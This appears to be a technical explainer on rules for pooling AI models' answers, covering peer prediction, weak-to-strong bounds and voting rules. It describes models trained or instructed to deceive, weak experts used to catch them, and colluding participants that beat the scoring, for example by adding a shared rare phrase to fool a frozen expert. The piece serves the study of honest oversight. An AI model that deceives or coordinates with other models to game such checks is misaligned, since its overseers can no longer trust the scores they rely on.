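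The method guarantees an incentive for honesty if all participants and experts know the same joint probabilities of everyone's honest answers and the experts report their probabilities truthfully. No participant can then expect to gain by lying when everyone else is honest, and no other stable set of strategies gives anyone a higher average payoff. The experts have a reason to be truthful because their score depends on the accuracy of their probabilities.

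Real models don't share the same beliefs. For that case, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is nearly optimal in large groups whose members' beliefs come from a common distribution. A sufficient size is

$$m,n \geq \frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\log\Bigl(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\Bigr).$$

In the formula, $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, $L_0$ limits how far members' beliefs differ, $\epsilon$ is the largest possible gain from lying, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With four answers, $I_0+L_0=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. Smaller groups might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

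In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, then served as participants and answered questions from 85 subjects. SmolLM, a 0.135-billion-parameter model with no extra training for the task, served as the expert. From its scores, the researchers built 120,000 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring response and used them for direct preference optimization. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by a judge model with 0.135 or 7 billion parameters.

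The result is weaker evidence for finding a correct minority. Three of the four participants were honest, so truthful answers were mostly in the majority. The same training also repaired a damaged model, but it hardly changed an ordinary Llama model and did not clearly improve it.

### Why a weak expert can work better

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores separate honest from deceptive responses. Judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. They explain that a weak expert depends on what it reads, so an honest response helps it much more than a misleading one does, whereas reading another response changes little for a strong expert because it can largely predict the other responses by itself.

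The results don't rise or fall steadily with the expert's size. When the participants were two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one honest and one deceptive, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 80 percent of the questions. A 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter expert on 74 percent.

Correctness is harder to detect than deception. The table shows the correlation between a response's score and whether its answer was right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

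| Parameters of expert or judge | 0.135B | 0.36B | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of labelled questions, so choosing a good one still requires some known answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by domain, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

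A model that is the only expert on a topic may also get no credit for what it knows, because the score rewards sharing information only if it helps to predict another response. The slides suggest a larger and more diverse group as a remedy, but describe this as a heuristic.

### The weak-to-strong disagreement bound

A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can become more accurate than its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate this improvement to how far the student still disagrees with the teacher after training. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of $f$ and $g$. Under the conditions below,

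$$d(\text{student},\text{truth}) \leq d(\text{teacher},\text{truth}) - d(\text{student},\text{teacher}).$$

The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by at least their disagreement, which anyone can measure without a key. The theorem has four conditions:

- The task is to predict a number, and squared error measures the mistakes.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a network's last linear layer.
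- Training finds the function in that set that is closest to the teacher's answers.
- The set contains the true function.

The proof is geometric. The student is the point in a convex set closest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in that set. The angle at the student between the lines to the teacher and the truth is therefore at least 90 degrees, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

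As a minimal example, suppose a student has to predict two quantities but can only give the same number for both:

| True values | Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 103 and 99 | 101 and 101 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 and 110 | 101 and 109 | 105 and 105 | 1 | 16 | 25 |

In the first row, the student can represent the truth, and its error falls by exactly the amount of disagreement. In the second row it can't, and it disagrees with the teacher because it has failed to learn something correct. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the strong and weak models in their simulations, where disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student had lost.

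In the main simulations, the gain was almost equal to the disagreement. A second version of the theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of examples, but it adds error terms. Those terms matter in practice. When small networks taught a larger one to predict a chemical property of molecules, the student's error exceeded the simple bound with each of the eight teachers. In one case it was 1.07, compared with a bound of 0.90.

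The original theorem doesn't cover choosing among answers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to a wider family of error measures, including cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Disagreement is then a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. But a lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee more right answers, since a model can improve its probabilities without changing which answer it ranks first.

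To apply the idea to a panel, one could train a strong student model on the majority answers and look at the questions where the student still disagrees with the majority. If the conditions hold, following the student lowers the average error. The conditions don't guarantee that the student is right on any particular question, so the bound can't replace a gate.

### Errors that the whole panel shares

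None of the selection rules can find an answer that no model gave. The surprisingly popular rule can even make a unanimous error look better. If every model gives the same wrong answer but predicts that only 90 percent of them will, that answer is more popular than predicted.

Where a correct minority remains, the original rule is at least designed to handle shared errors. It discounts the Philadelphia vote because people expected so many others to answer yes. Optimal Weight can instead favor models that share errors. Suppose two models with 70 percent accuracy always give the same answer, and an independent third model has 90 percent accuracy. Each member of the pair agrees with the third model on 66 percent of questions. The agreement formula then estimates the accuracy of the pair at 100 percent and that of the third model at 66 percent, so the rule chooses the pair's answer whenever the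 third model disagrees, even though the third model is the most accurate.

Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cover variation in question difficulty, which makes models fail together, but still assume that errors on any single question are independent. Kohli's shuffling test suggests that difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation between models' errors. Ai and colleagues also tested 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. Majority voting was right on 17.2 percent, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 18.7 percent and Optimal Weight on 24.8 percent. The right answer can have at most two votes on these questions, so majority voting can only be right by breaking a tie. If it breaks ties at random, its 17.2 percent score implies that about 34 percent of the questions were ties that included the right answer. Better tie-breaking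 can't help on the rest, because either a wrong answer had the most votes or no model was right.

Peer prediction rewards participants for reporting what they believe, even if they are mistaken. If A and B honestly think that the coat's two price changes cancel, each one's response helps an expert predict the other's. C's correct calculation gets a higher reward only if it helps the expert predict their mistaken answers better than their own responses do. To check whether the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues used different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The main pattern remained, but they were testing deception, not honest mistakes that several models share.

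The weak-to-strong bound still holds for shared errors, but the guaranteed gain can be very small. If both true values are 100 and the teacher gives 103 and 105, the student in the example above learns 104 for both. The disagreement is 1, and the error falls only from 17 to 16, because training removes just the part of the error that the student can't reproduce.

### Coordinated answers

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the surprisingly popular rule assumes respondents who don't act strategically. In the Philadelphia model, a small group can defeat it by voting yes and predicting that nobody else will. If the group makes up a share $c$ of the respondents, the wrong answer wins when

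$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1-c)+c > \tfrac{17}{21}(1-c),$$

which happens as soon as $c$ exceeds one eighth. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, that rewards accurate predictions and so makes false ones costly.

Optimal Weight has no such protection. Models that coordinate their answers agree more often, and the method treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy, as it did with the identical pair.

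To test peer prediction, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models among four Llama participants. With Mistral-7B as the expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest models still scored higher in an even split, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a participant that switched to deception on its own generally lowered its score. This matches the theorem, which covers one participant deciding to lie but not several agreeing to lie together.

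A simpler trick may work on a frozen expert. Suppose several participants add the same rare phrase to every response. If the expert gives the phrase a probability of 0.0001 at first and 0.5 after seeing it in another response, the phrase alone adds log 5,000, or 8.5, to the score. An expert that kept learning would come to give the phrase a high probability from the start, and the gain would disappear, but the expert in the training experiment was frozen.

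A strong student can't correct a systematic error that its teachers share if it can learn that error. If several teachers add 4 to every value and the student can do the same, it copies them exactly. The student and teachers then don't disagree, so the guaranteed gain is zero. To measure how vulnerable a particular panel is to shared errors, one can take a labelled sample, replace several members' answers with the same wrong answer, run the method again, and count how often it selects that answer.
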